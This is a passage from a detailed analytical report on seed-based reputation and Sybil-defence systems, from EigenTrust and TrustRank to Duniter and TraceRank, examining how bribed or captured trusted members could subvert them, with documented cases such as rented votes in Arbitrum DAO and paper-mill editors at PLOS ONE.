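EigenTrust subtracts bad downloads from good ones, so a supplier with 10,000 good and 9,980 bad downloads gets the same local rating as one with 20 good and none bad. EigenTrust++, a proposed replacement, divides good downloads by the total instead. It also has each peer give more weight to raters whose past ratings agree with its own, and restricts the spread of trust between peers whose ratings differ. In simulations, EigenTrust++ did about as well as EigenTrust in models A and B and much better in C and D.

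These changes offer little protection against a bribed seed. EigenTrust++ still restarts at the pre-trusted peers, and it compares two members' ratings only for peers that both have dealt with. If nobody else has dealt with a new account, a seed could endorse it without appearing to disagree with anyone.

### A slanderer with starting trust

Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012), in *Flow-based reputation*, considered attackers who are themselves pre-trusted. In their system, a central authority gives each user x a starting reputation s_x between 0 and 1 and combines it with other users' ratings:

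r_x = (1 − α)s_x + α Σ_y (r_y / ℓ) A_xy

Here r_x is the final score of user x, A_xy is the rating that user y gives x, and ℓ is the sum of all scores. Ratings run from 0 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and 0.5 is neutral. Users' ratings have weight α, so 1 − α plays a role similar to EigenTrust's restart probability. Each rating counts in proportion to the rater's share of all reputation, r_y/ℓ.

Each user in the simulated marketplace had a true level of trustworthiness. Thirty percent of the possible ratings came from past dealings and were within 0.1 of the true level, and the rest were neutral. In one test, a single attacker among 100 users tried to ruin another user's reputation by rating the target 0, giving high ratings to those who had rated the target badly, and rating the rest 0.

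Giving more users a starting reputation of 1 weakened the attack as long as the attacker was not one of them. Simone and colleagues concluded that including the attacker among these users would make the countermeasure "completely ineffective". For a similar test of self-promotion with 200 users, they said only that including the attacker would reduce the countermeasure's power.

The researchers' evidence for complete failure comes from an experiment in which all 100 users, including the attacker and the target, had the same starting reputation. Raising it from 0 towards 1 for everyone at once hardly changed the damage to the target. The researchers describe the curves as almost flat but give no figure for the change. This differs from corrupting one member of a small seed set, because no user had more starting trust than another.

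The equation gives a rough estimate for a small seed set. If α is 0.5 and ratings average 0.5, an ordinary user has a score of about 0.25, and a seed with a starting reputation of 1 has about 0.75. The table shows how much weight an attacker's ratings would carry in a network of 100 users.

| Number of seeds | Attacker is an ordinary user | Attacker is a seed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83% | 2.5% |
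| 50 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 100 | – | 1% |

Adding seeds reduces a corrupt seed's influence by the same proportion as an ordinary attacker's, so the countermeasure partly works. But at these settings a corrupt seed always has three times as much influence as an ordinary attacker. Even with 50 seeds, it has more than the 1 per cent it would have if everybody started with equal trust.

Simone and colleagues measured the effect of choosing a seed wrongly. In a network of 1,000 users with α at 0.9, adding a user to the pre-trusted set raised that user's score by about 0.1, which is 1 − α, and barely changed anyone else's. Raising α therefore limits the benefit of undeserved starting trust but weakens protection against slander and fake accounts. EigenTrust's restart probability involves the same trade-off.

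In a test of fake accounts, an attacker among 200 users created fakes, none of them seeds, to slander a pre-trusted target. When there were as many fakes as original users, the target still had about 40 per cent of its former score. Adding honest seeds helped a little, and lowering α helped much more.

### Finding good seeds on the web

The main question for TrustRank, a method that separates honest websites from spam, was which sites to inspect as possible seeds. Gyöngyi and colleagues used artificial web graphs to compare choosing pages by high PageRank with choosing them by inverse PageRank. Inverse PageRank reverses the links and favours pages from which trust can reach many others. It was slightly better at finding useful seeds.

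They then applied it to the real web, where the highest-ranked candidates included a lot of spam. Spammers had copied the Open Directory, a large catalogue of websites, and their copies linked to so many sites that they looked like excellent seeds. The researchers took the top 25,000 candidates and removed sites missing from the major web directories, which left about 7,900. One of them inspected the first 1,250 and accepted 178 as seeds. An identifiable organisation, such as a university or a company, also had to control each accepted site's content.

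To test TrustRank, Gyöngyi and colleagues examined a sample of 1,000 sites. Of these, 748 were usable for the comparison, including 135 spam sites. They divided the web into 20 groups by PageRank, then into groups of the same sizes by TrustRank. The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam, while nearly a fifth of the usable sites in the second PageRank group were spam. TrustRank could not sort the more than 13 million sites that no other site linked to, because trust could not reach them.

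These results show that carefully chosen seeds work well against spammers who do not control any of them. The researchers did not test how quickly the results would get worse if spam sites replaced some of the 178 seeds. By the formula for a corrupted seed, one seed that linked only to a closed group of spam sites would give the group at least 0.48 per cent of the trust, about 148,000 times what one site would get if trust were divided equally among the 31 million sites.

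Jiang, Zhang and colleagues later challenged the preference for a small, carefully inspected seed set. They found that small sets strongly biased the top results towards the seeds, and that a large set chosen automatically could work better. Their result concerns the quality of rankings. An automatic method would also have to avoid the copied directories that inverse PageRank ranked too highly.

### When some of the labels are wrong

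Gong, Frank and Mittal (2013), in *SybilBelief*, deliberately gave their system bad starting information. SybilBelief uses a small set of accounts labelled as honest, which serve as its seeds, and usually some accounts labelled as Sybil identities. It assumes that connected accounts tend to be of the same kind. If every neighbour's label is known and nothing else is known about account v, the chance that v is honest is

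P(v is honest) = 1 / (1 + e^(−J(h − s)))

where h is the number of v's honest neighbours, s is the number of its Sybil neighbours and J is the strength of the link between neighbours. With the strength used in the experiments, an account with three honest neighbours and two Sybil neighbours has a 90 per cent chance of being honest. In practice, most labels are unknown, so accounts repeatedly exchange estimates with their neighbours until the estimates settle. A wrong label has little effect if correct ones outnumber it.

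The first test used an artificial network of 1,000 honest accounts and a Sybil region, with 500 attack edges between them. The researchers labelled 100 honest and Sybil accounts, deliberately mislabelling up to 49 per cent of them. At 49 per cent, SybilBelief accepted three times as many Sybil identities as it did with correct labels, rejected fewer than three honest accounts and identified all the wrong labels. At 50 per cent or more, no method could work, because correct labels would no longer outnumber wrong ones.

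Gong and colleagues also compared seeds (labelled accounts) at the ends of attack edges with seeds elsewhere, and found no difference in the number of Sybil identities accepted. This suggests that an attacker gains little from befriending an honest seed under this method, at least when the attack has many other links to honest accounts.

They then used the structure of three real networks: 43,953 Facebook users, 82,168 users of the technology site Slashdot and 224,832 email addresses. Each network served as the honest region and a copy of it as the Sybil region. SybilBelief received 100 honest labels and 100 Sybil labels. Two older random-walk methods each received the kind of label they could use. SybilRank starts from known honest accounts, and CIA starts from known Sybil identities.

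The score was the chance that a randomly chosen honest account ranked above a randomly chosen Sybil identity. When 10 out of 100 labels were wrong, both older methods scored much lower, while SybilBelief's score hardly changed. This result fits SybilRank's design, which divides the starting trust equally among the labelled accounts. Ten mislabelled Sybil identities would therefore put a tenth of that trust inside the Sybil region.

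SybilBelief tolerated these errors even with few Sybil labels. In a separate test on the Facebook network, it started with 100 accounts labelled honest, ten of them wrongly, and only one labelled Sybil. It did slightly worse than with correct labels, but far better than two older methods that each start from a single honest account.

A wrong label is an imperfect model of a bribed seed. Gong and colleagues were considering cases such as a stolen account or a Sybil identity added to a list of trusted accounts. In their tests, the wrongly labelled accounts were among others of their true kind, Sybil or honest, which makes the errors easier to find. A bribed founder would still have many honest friends, and one extra endorsement for the briber might not look suspicious. The attack edges were also random, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no real Sybil identities to test.

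Real attackers do not always form a separate region. Gong and colleagues cite research that found that friendships on RenRen, then China's largest social network, did not separate honest users from fake ones. SybilBelief's results do not apply to such a network, however good its seeds are.

### Later work on labels and collusion

Research on fake accounts has since moved towards systems that learn from examples. *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) describes a progression from random walks and exchanges of estimates to machine learning, and more recently to graph neural networks, which learn patterns from the connections between accounts as well as from their profiles and posts. Some recent studies also test such systems against deliberate attacks.

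Connections remain useful because the operator of a fake account can now generate a convincing profile but cannot force real people to accept friend requests. The new systems also have a version of the seed problem, because they are trained on accounts labelled as real or fake, and Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan report that these labels are few and often wrong. One study labelled every account that disappeared within a certain period as fake and the rest as real, although real people also close their accounts and sophisticated fakes can last for years.

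This makes SybilBelief's tests relevant to current systems. However, a wrong training label can distort what the system learns about fake accounts in general, while a corrupt EigenTrust seed sends trust to particular accounts. An experiment on wrong labels in a neural network would therefore not measure the effect of a bribed seed in EigenTrust.

EigenTrust is still used as a standard for comparison. Cotronei et al. (2025), in *Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents*, call it one of the most effective methods for detecting malicious agents. Their work deals with colluding groups, but EigenTrust's original experiments show that it is effective against such groups only when no seed belongs to the group.

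### What the experimenter decides

In all these experiments, the researchers chose how many trusted members would be corrupt. Kamvar and colleagues chose none, and Gong and colleagues chose shares of up to 49 per cent. These choices are reasonable for measuring damage, but they are not estimates of how often people take bribes.

Suppose a simulation shows that one corrupt seed would divert $28,000 from a community's annual grant budget of $100,000. The expected annual loss is $280 if the chance of bribery is 1 per cent a year, and $8,400 if it is 30 per cent. The simulation does not estimate that chance, so running it more times would not show which figure is closer to the truth.

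The simulations also leave out the price of a bribe. A simulation might help to estimate q in the formula q(V + S) by measuring how often a detection method catches a false endorsement. It cannot show whether the community would then punish the seed, how much the seed values its future income, or whether the seed would refuse on principle. Researchers could program simulated seeds to accept any offer above a threshold, but the number of bribes would then depend on the threshold they chose.

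Simulations that corrupt seeds at random can underestimate the damage from an attacker who picks the most influential seeds and pays them to hide what they have done. Records of real networks can show whether people behave this way, but they mostly contain bribes that somebody discovered.

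## What happened in networks that used seeds

Real networks can provide evidence that simulations cannot, because their members had actual reasons to take or refuse money. Most of the recorded attacks on these networks used impersonation, stolen passwords or fake friendships rather than bribes. This is weak evidence that seeds resist bribery, because the network with the longest record had little worth stealing, and several of those that now distribute money are too new to have much of a record.

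### Advogato

Levien was one of Advogato's four seeds, and replacing a seed meant changing the site's code. He considered letting users choose their own seeds, but nobody had felt a strong need for it.

Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master. The software ran the trust calculation once for each level, counting only certifications at that level or above. It then gave each member the highest level at which it accepted them. Accepted members could post articles and comments and edit information about software projects. About 18 months after the launch in November 1999, the network had more than 1,000 active members. According to *Advogato Trust Metric*, a wiki note that Levien signed, people who met the criteria were routinely certified within an hour of joining.

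Levien wrote that Advogato had remarkably little spam and abuse for a message board, and called this "strong anecdotal evidence" that the trust rule worked. The evidence is only anecdotal because he gave no counts of spam and had no similar site without the rule for comparison. His draft's section on experimental results is mostly a list of figures he still meant to add. *Bowling Alone and Trust Decline in Social Network Sites* (Massa, Salvetti and Tomasoni, 2009) analysed four years of Advogato's trust network. Levien handed the site to another maintainer in 2007, and it closed in 2016.

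One fake account showed how little checking went into some certifications. Somebody registered the username "rms" and claimed to be Richard Stallman, the leader of the free-software movement. Ruderman reported that by December 2004, 288 members had certified the account as a Master, the fourth-highest total on the site. The trust calculation accepted it at that level. One of those members was "reasonably sure" that the account was not Stallman's but certified it anyway because the real Stallman deserved the honour.

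The account got this far by using a famous name, without needing a bribe. Its owner could then have certified others. If one of the 288 was a seed, the account had a capacity of 200 and could have let in up to 199 fake accounts.

Ruderman also noticed that members had reasons to certify people they did not fully trust. Certifications were public, which discouraged careless ones but made it awkward to deny a friend the top level. They also affected a filter for members' diaries, so people had a reason to certify anyone whose diary they enjoyed. Luke Leighton, who replied to Levien on the wiki, added that one certification from a trusted Master was enough to create another Master, and proposed requiring more than one.

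MeatballWiki describes a more serious attack, in which spammers got into a few trusted members' accounts through weak passwords and used those accounts to certify a cluster of spam accounts. The article gives no date or source and does not identify any victim as a seed. If the description is accurate, the spammers did capture trusted accounts, though by theft rather than payment.

Levien's remark that the fixed seeds had caused no problems in practice is only limited evidence that seeds resist bribery. On Advogato, the main gain from bribing a seed was the right to post on a message board, and a spammer who could guess a password could get that right without bribing anyone.

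### SybilRank at Tuenti

Attackers had more to gain from Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. It had 11 million users, and fake accounts on such networks can spread spam, inflate ratings and collect private information. Unlike the members of a decentralised network, Tuenti's owners could inspect and delete any account. They employed 14 people full-time to do this, but the staff relied on users' complaints, and only about 5 per cent of the accounts they inspected were fake.

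*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presented SybilRank, a method for giving the staff a better list. It divides the starting trust equally among its seeds, a set of accounts known to be real. At each step, every account passes all its trust to its friends in equal shares. The method stops after a number of steps roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts, then divides each account's trust by its number of friends.

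The early stop is essential. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are real people who are all friends, and Mal, Mia and Max are fake accounts that have all befriended one another. Cleo has also accepted a friend request from Mal. Ana is the only seed and starts with one unit of trust.

| Account | Friends | Trust after step 1 | Trust after step 2 | Trust per friend after step 2 | Trust per friend in the long run |
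|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (seed) | 2 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.071 |
| Ben | 2 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.071 |
| Cleo | 3 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.071 |
| Mal | 3 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| Mia | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.071 |
| Max | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.071 |

After two steps, every fake account ranks below every real one, because little trust has crossed the single friendship between the two groups. In the long run, all six accounts would have the same trust per friend, and the ranking would be useless.

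In the same example, if Max were mistakenly chosen as a second seed, the two halves of the network would be mirror images, and the method could not tell real accounts from fakes. With fifty seeds, one such mistake would put only 2 per cent of the starting trust among the fakes. Cao and colleagues recommend using many seeds for this reason, and adding seeds doesn't increase the amount of computation SybilRank needs.

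SybilRank used several seeds to cover a network's separate communities, because real users with few links to any seed would otherwise receive little trust and look like fakes. Any real account can serve as a seed, which makes it harder for an attacker to identify the accounts to target. In tests where fake accounts made friends close to the seeds, SybilRank's accuracy fell only moderately.

At Tuenti, almost all of the 50,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most suspicious were fake, as were about 90 per cent of the top 200,000. An employee could review about 300 reports an hour, so reviewing 200,000 accounts would take about 670 hours and find about 180,000 fakes. In the same time, staff working from users' complaints would find 10,000.

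These measurements on real accounts are the best evidence that trust spreading from seeds can find fakes on a large scale. But they cover only the accounts that SybilRank flagged. A fake with many real friends could rank among the honest users, and nobody would inspect it. *Íntegro* (2017) argues that attackers can befriend many real users with simple social engineering, which undermines the assumption behind SybilRank.

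A later test at Tuenti supports this criticism. Boshmaf and others (2016) compared SybilRank with a system called Íntegro, which predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes. Íntegro's precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, was up to ten times as high as SybilRank's. Precision can't exceed 100 per cent, so SybilRank's must have been far below the 90 per cent of the first test for at least some of the accounts in this comparison.

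Neither comparison involved bribed seeds. Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank to tolerate seeds chosen by mistake, and a company that runs its own network can replace a bad seed without anyone else's agreement.

### Duniter and the power of any five members

Duniter is software for running cryptocurrencies that pay every member a kind of basic income. Anyone with a second account would be paid twice, so members must certify that each account belongs to a different person. Ğ1, the first currency to use Duniter, has no permanent seeds. Its founders had to form a group that satisfied the membership rules, but those rules give founders no special power afterwards. Each member needs five certifications, so the smallest possible founding group is six people who have all certified one another.

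Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, examined a simplified version of the rules. With Ğ1's settings, they are:

- Every member needs certifications from at least five others.
- No member can certify more than 100 people.
- At least 80 per cent of "referent" members must be able to reach each member through a chain of no more than five certifications.

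Referent members are those who have issued and received enough certifications, about five of each in a network of Ğ1's size. They partly serve as seeds, because everyone else has to be close to most of them, but no designer picks them. There is also a licence under which members should certify only people they know well enough.

Five dishonest members can together certify a fake account, and so could five honest members who had taken bribes. The attackers use fewer of their own certifications if the fakes certify one another than if all five attackers certify every fake. The first fake needs certifications from all five attackers, the second needs them from four attackers and the first fake, and so on. After four fakes, each new one needs only one certification from an attacker, because the four most recent fakes can supply the rest.

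If the attackers have c unused certifications between them, this method creates c − 10 fakes in the first layer. Each of these typically has 96 certifications left to create a second layer, and the process can continue for five layers. The total is

(c − 10) × (1 + 96 + 96² + 96³ + 96⁴)

With c = 250, this comes to about 20 billion fake accounts, roughly the worst case Isenmann gives for Ğ1. It could happen only if every referent member had certified all the attackers directly. Isenmann considers that impossible in practice, since people can maintain stable relationships with only about 150 others. In a real network, the fakes in later layers are soon too far from the referent members.

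Isenmann estimated a more realistic figure using Ğ1's actual network from April 2020, which had 2,590 members. He drew 100,000 random groups of five and calculated how many fakes each group could add with a simple strategy. Most groups could add about 100, and a few about 1,500.

According to the abstract, the rules can prevent large attacks in practice. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because it comes from the simple strategy, which wastes certifications and which Isenmann himself calls "not efficient at all". The typical result of 100 fakes is what five attackers can create if each of them certifies every fake. If they had all 500 certifications available and each attacker was close enough to the referent members, the economical method would create 490 fakes in the first layer alone. The results are therefore estimates of what an unsophisticated attacker could do, rather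 than upper limits.

The model also leaves out two Ğ1 rules, one that hinders attackers and one that might help them. Members can issue only one certification every five days, so using all 100 takes more than 16 months, which gives other members time to notice. Ğ1 also removes members who no longer satisfy the distance rule. Isenmann points out that attackers might use this to push out honest members, by creating so many fake referent members that honest people are no longer within the required distance of 80 per cent of all referent members.

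Ğ1 has no permanent seeds, so nobody in it has the power of an Advogato founder, but a briber can choose from thousands of people and needs only five. Tighter limits would restrict honest members too because, as Isenmann observes, the rules treat five attackers the same as five honest people introducing their friends. He analyses possible attacks, not whether anyone has tried one.

### Real people with accounts for sale

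Some networks are designed to make certification less dependent on endorsers. Isenmann mentions two other basic-income currencies, PopCoin and Encointer, whose users each receive one identifier at a physical gathering. If all gatherings take place at the same time, nobody can attend two. This is close to the simultaneous test that Douceur's proof requires, but the limited resource is a person's physical presence instead of computing power.

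The gathering shows that a real person collected the identifier, but not who will use it the next day. Suppose an identifier brings in $5 a month and its holder agrees to rent it out for $2. An attacker who rents 1,000 of them makes $3,000 a month, and the network's records show 1,000 different people. Making people attend again each month would force the attacker to keep paying them, but wouldn't make the deal unprofitable. Other networks that aim to give each person one account, such as BrightID, Proof of Humanity and Idena, also face this problem.

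Cao and colleagues cite a report that 1.5 million fake or stolen Facebook accounts were on sale in February 2010. That figure does not show how many real people would rent out their own accounts, which would depend on the price and on what else they used the account for. A person has more reason to keep an account full of messages from friends than an identifier used only to collect a payment.

### TrustGraph's experts and Farcaster's influencers

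TrustGraph launched in November 2024 to choose experts who would assess grant applications for the Localism Fund. Hartnell and Battaglia name its three seeds as Monty Merlin, Benjamin Life and Patricia Parkinson. Experts attach a confidence level to each endorsement, up to 100 per cent for people they have worked with directly. A calculation similar to PageRank turns these endorsements into scores, which ranged from 34 to 1,811, with a median of 76. The scores help determine how much experts earn, from $200 to $1,200 for each level of contribution.

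Hartnell and Battaglia list "Sybil Resistance Achieved" among the pilot's results, on the grounds that trust travels no more than three endorsements from the seeds. This claim is based on the design, as they describe no real or simulated attack on the network. They also call the pilot "days-old". A three-step limit can stop long chains of fake accounts, but an account that a bribed seed endorses directly is only one step from that seed.

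They also argue that the founders can't become permanently entrenched because their influence decays as trust spreads. But in a method that restarts at the seeds, as EigenTrust does, the restarts guarantee the founders a minimum level of influence. Trust weakens with distance from the seeds, but the founders' influence doesn't fade over time unless somebody changes the seed list.

Experts on TrustGraph lose no score when they endorse others. Hartnell and Battaglia present this as a way to encourage growth, and it probably does help a network of 65 people expand. It also means that an expert who sells an endorsement loses nothing unless someone finds out and acts on it.

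Twelve outsiders joined through the review route, which has a different weakness. An applicant with convincing false credentials could join by deceiving only the seeds' operators, without befriending any existing member. The pilot does not show how well the operators could detect such a fraud.

Farcaster's global ranking spreads its starting trust much more widely, over more than 70 well-known accounts. The ranking software has a setting that Karma3 Labs calls seed confidence, a percentage that controls how strongly the seeds affect the scores and corresponds to the restart probability in EigenTrust. With 70 equal seeds and a setting of 15 per cent, an attacker who bought all of one seed's endorsements would get at least 0.85/70, or 1.2 per cent, of all trust. At a setting of 50 per cent, the minimum would be 0.7 per cent.

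That is small compared with the 28 per cent from one of three seeds, but on a large network it could still be thousands of times an ordinary user's share. Karma3 Labs' advice to choose prudent seeds follows from the mathematics, but it is a company's guidance about its own product and includes no measurements of attacks.

### EigenKarma, where everyone was a seed

In early 2023, a group of volunteers tried EigenKarma, a system that treated every upvote on a forum or chat server as a small endorsement of the person who wrote the post. It calculated trust separately for each user from that user's own past upvotes, so bribing one famous member would have had little effect on users who did not trust that member.

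The volunteers tested EigenKarma in a few online communities and looked for more. The lead developer sought $75,000 to work on it full-time for a year, but the project later fell largely into disuse. The short trial therefore suggests that such a system is hard to keep running, but it provides little evidence of how well the system would resist paid attackers.

In discussions of the system, users pointed out that if they upvoted a good post by someone with poor judgement, they would also give weight to that person's upvotes. Advogato's diary filter had a similar fault, because in both systems one click served two purposes.

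The other problem was privacy, because anyone could open a blank account, upvote one person, and see something close to that person's trust network. A supporter of the project acknowledged that an attacker might use this to find someone the target trusted who could be compromised. Personal trust therefore does not protect a particular target if an attacker can look up whose opinions that target relies on.

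### TraceRank and the price of one purchase

TraceRank applies similar ideas to software agents that buy services from one another. It works with x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for an online service one request at a time, and counts each payment as an endorsement of the seller.

TraceRank's seeds are accounts with a starting score calculated from outside information. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* suggests using trading performance, activity on Farcaster, known organisations, and records from ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for registries of agents' identities and reputations. The paper says that agents can then build trust "without privileged curators", but somebody still has to choose the sources and decide how much each counts. An attacker who bought a good reputation on Farcaster could also carry it over to TraceRank.

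A service i has the score

r_i = s_i + α Σ_j w_ji r_j

Here r_j is the score of payer j, α is a number between 0 and 1, and w_ji is the payer's share of all payments to the service. A payment of v dollars that is t days old counts as log(1 + v) × e^(−λt), where λ sets how quickly old payments lose weight. The shares for each service add up to 1, so apart from its own starting score, a service gets α times the weighted average score of its payers.

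If a service has only one customer, that customer's share is therefore 1, whether the payment was a cent or a million dollars. The table shows scores for services that have no starting score, with α = 0.85 and all payments made on the same day.

| Payments to the service | Score |
|---|---|
| 10,000 payments of $1 from accounts with no reputation | 0 |
| 50 payments of $100 from customers who each score 100 | 85 |
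| One payment of $0.01 from a customer who scores 100 | 85 |
| 50 payments of $100 from customers who each score 100, and 333 payments of $1 from accounts with no reputation | 42.5 |

The first two rows follow the paper's example, in which a spam service has 10,000 worthless customers and an honest one has 50 good customers. TraceRank correctly ranks the honest service higher. But a new service that makes a single one-cent sale to a reputable customer gets the same score as the honest service with $5,000 in sales.

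An attacker could therefore cheaply bribe a highly rated payer to buy something from them. As the seller, the attacker would get the purchase price back, so the real cost would be the transaction fee and the bribe. The bribe might be small, since buying a cheap service is normal behaviour and a bribed purchase looks like any other. In the price formula q(V + S), q would be close to zero.

The attacker may not have to bribe anybody. It could sell a reputable customer something genuine for a cent, and the payment would count as an endorsement even if the customer was disappointed, because TraceRank's formula includes no complaints or refunds.

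Unlike EigenTrust, TraceRank also doesn't limit the total trust that one member can pass on. An EigenTrust seed has one unit of trust to divide, so if it sells endorsements to a hundred buyers equally, each gets a hundredth. TraceRank divides up the payments each service receives, rather than those each customer makes. A customer with a score of 100 could therefore buy from a hundred new services and give each the full 85.

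The last row of the table shows how the average can also hurt honest services. A rival who sends 333 payments of $1 from new accounts halves the score of a service that has earned $5,000. The small payments have so much effect because the logarithm reduces the weight of large ones. This attack costs the rival $333, which goes to the victim, plus fees.

A search then multiplies the TraceRank score by a measure of how well the service's description matches the request. This measure offers little protection, because the attacker writes the description. The attack would be more expensive if the formula required a minimum number of reputable customers or divided up each customer's endorsements, but the published design does neither.

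*Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* mentions a reference implementation, which shows that TraceRank's designers had working code by October 2025. The paper reports no experiments and no figures for users or searches, and it leaves comparisons with other ranking methods to future work. The claim that TraceRank resists Sybil attacks therefore depends entirely on the paper's equations.

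## Documented cases of trusted gatekeepers being bought or captured

The accounts of Advogato, TrustGraph and Farcaster described so far contain no proven case of a designated seed taking money for its endorsements, which would be the most direct evidence that seeds can be bought. These accounts cover only a few networks, some of them very new, so they can't rule out that some seed has sold an endorsement.

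People have bought or captured other positions of trust, however, and some of those positions are similar enough to a seed's to be informative.

### Rented votes in Arbitrum

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) governs it, and members have one vote per ARB token. Members can lend their votes to a delegate or rent them out through LobbyFi, a platform that sells them to whoever will pay.

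On 6 April 2025, somebody using the name hitmonlee.eth paid 5 ether, about $10,000, to rent 19.3 million votes in Arbitrum DAO and cast them for a candidate for its oversight and transparency committee. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* valued the tokens behind those votes at more than $6.5 million. These votes outweighed those of established participants such as Wintermute and L2Beat. According to blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025), the purchase helped the candidate win the seat, which paid 66 ether.

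The buyer therefore paid about 0.15 per cent of what the tokens would have cost. Ignoring the work the seat involved, anyone who expected to receive the whole reward would have needed the votes to raise the candidate's chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points to break even. The voting record can't show whether this buyer had any share in the reward.

The votes were cheap because the people who rented them out risked little. They kept their tokens and put no reputation at stake, like people who rent out an identifier from a basic-income network. A bad committee might lower the price of the tokens, but each holder would bear only a small part of that loss. The votes were on a public blockchain, so nobody had to uncover the deal, and a crypto analyst who writes as Ignas described it two days later.

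These token holders were not much like seeds, because nobody had chosen them for their judgement. Delegates such as L2Beat were more like seeds, since other members had trusted them by name, but the buyer outvoted them rather than bribing them. In EigenTrust, an attacker can't outvote the seeds, because the restarts go to whoever is on the seed list. But if a network's token holders elected its seeds, an attacker could rent enough votes to choose them without approaching any seed.

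### A test on the Security Council

The security company blockful, in *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, described an attempt of this kind on a more powerful body. Arbitrum's Security Council has twelve members, and nine of them must sign an emergency change to the network's software. Four corrupt members could block such a change by refusing to sign, which would leave only eight signatures.

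The company stood for a seat and bought votes for itself through LobbyFi, paying 1.4 ether according to another forum member. It announced the purchase and promised to resign if it won. It lost because delegates who had kept some of their votes in reserve used them to push it out of the six winning places. They could do this only because they learned of the purchase while they still had votes to cast. Voters in these elections can't change a vote once they have cast it, so a buyer who acted secretly in the last hour might have left them too little time to respond.

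After the election, blockful estimated that a guaranteed seat requires about 30 million ARB, which would cost about $8.5 million to buy. Renting 30 million votes at the rate hitmonlee.eth paid would cost about $15,500, if LobbyFi had that many to offer. The limited supply of votes for rent therefore protects the council more than the token's price does. Candidates must also pass a nomination round and an identity check, although blockful questioned whether these are sufficient.

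Several members of the DAO supported the test. Entropy, another participant in Arbitrum's governance, did not object to vote buying itself, but accused blockful of turning a theoretical weakness into a real one during a live election. It warned that rewarding this would encourage others to create emergencies. A developer who had worked on the council's contracts added that even a winner who resigned immediately could leave the council temporarily one signer short. In reply, blockful wrote that it had raised the risk months earlier and failed to get a grant to study it.

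The company wants funding, so its warnings deserve some caution, but the purchase itself is on public record. The reply also included the claim that candidates already offer services or favours in exchange for votes. This would matter more if true, but the reply included no examples. Favours are not recorded on a blockchain, so the payments visible in Arbitrum may be only part of the trade.

### Links on well-ranked websites

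PageRank and TrustRank treat a web link as an endorsement, so a writer who sells links on a well-ranked website is doing much the same thing as a seed member who takes a bribe. In December 2017 the journalist Jon Christian reported in *The Outline* that marketers were paying people who wrote for well-known publications to mention their clients in ordinary-looking articles. Several writers admitted to him that they had taken the money. The articles did not disclose the payments, so readers had no way to know about them.

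In this trade, freelance contributors sell trust that a publication has built over many years, and a single link can use up some of it. A contributor risks only future commissions, which are worth far less than the publication's reputation, so a marketer can get the publication's endorsement for the amount it takes to bribe the contributor. Appointing institutions as seeds has the same weakness. TrustRank requires an identifiable organisation to control each seed site, which keeps out anonymous spammers but not a dishonest employee or contributor.

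The comparison with seeds is otherwise close, because the ranking method itself passes the trust on. The main difference is scale. A large publication is one of many millions of sites, so a single link from it moves much less of the total trust than a corrupted seed in a set of ten would.

Google has long banned paying for links to influence its rankings, and it asks sites to label paid links in their code so that the ranking can disregard them. In March 2024 it announced a rule against what it calls site reputation abuse, which it began enforcing that May. The rule bars websites from publishing other companies' pages to exploit the site's own good ranking. Google's example was a trusted educational website that hosts reviews of payday loans. In November 2024 Google clarified that the rule applies even when the site's owner is closely involved in producing the pages.

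An insider can sell a website's standing by selling links without the editor's knowledge, and the owner can sell it by renting out a section of the site. Google can punish both by lowering the site's rank, whereas members of a decentralised network would have to agree before removing a seed.

### Journal editors and paper mills

Academic journals rely on editors much as reputation networks rely on seeds. A journal appoints editors by name, and each paper they accept gains some of the journal's standing. Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research papers and authorship slots on them, therefore have a reason to pay editors. Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world’s scientific literature* describes a busy online market in which even editors are for sale. It reports publishers' estimates that about 2 per cent of papers submitted to most journals are probably fake.

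In 2024 the journal *Science* published an investigation with the website Retraction Watch. Research Professional News reported that it found signs of misconduct by over 30 editors at respected journals, and evidence that many more might be involved. Research Professional News also quoted a code of conduct that forbids editors to accept payments their publisher has not authorised in writing and requires them to report any such offer immediately.

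Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, looked for the effects of such arrangements in published papers. Their main example was PLOS ONE, a large journal that names the editor who handled each article. It had published 276,956 articles since 2006 and retracted 702 of them. For each of its 18,329 editors, the researchers counted the accepted articles that the journal later retracted and compared that count with the number expected by chance, given each year's retraction rate. Twenty-two editors had accepted significantly more retracted articles than chance would predict.

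Some editors had accepted unusually many articles that drew comments on PubPeer, a website where scientists mostly report problems in published work. Others had written papers that went unusually often to editors already under suspicion. Including both groups brought the total to 45. The table compares these 45 with the other editors, using totals calculated from the published percentages.

| | The 45 flagged editors | All other editors |
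|---|---|---|
| Share of editors | 0.25% | 99.75% |
| Articles accepted | about 3,600 | about 273,400 |
| Articles later retracted | about 212 | about 490 |
| Retraction rate | 5.9% | 0.18% |

The flagged editors handled 30.2 per cent of all the retracted articles. This share is high partly because the researchers selected many of the editors for their retractions. Chance is a poor explanation, though, since the statistical test keeps the expected share of false alarms at 5 per cent, or about one of the 22.

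The links between the editors are stronger evidence of cooperation. Between 2020 and 2023, a group of editors at institutions in four countries sent most of their own submissions to one another. PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of the articles that this group accepted, with nearly identical notices about authorship, competing interests and peer review. Authors at PLOS ONE can recommend an editor, so a dishonest author can recommend a cooperative one. Of the 45 flagged editors, 25 had also written articles that the journal retracted.

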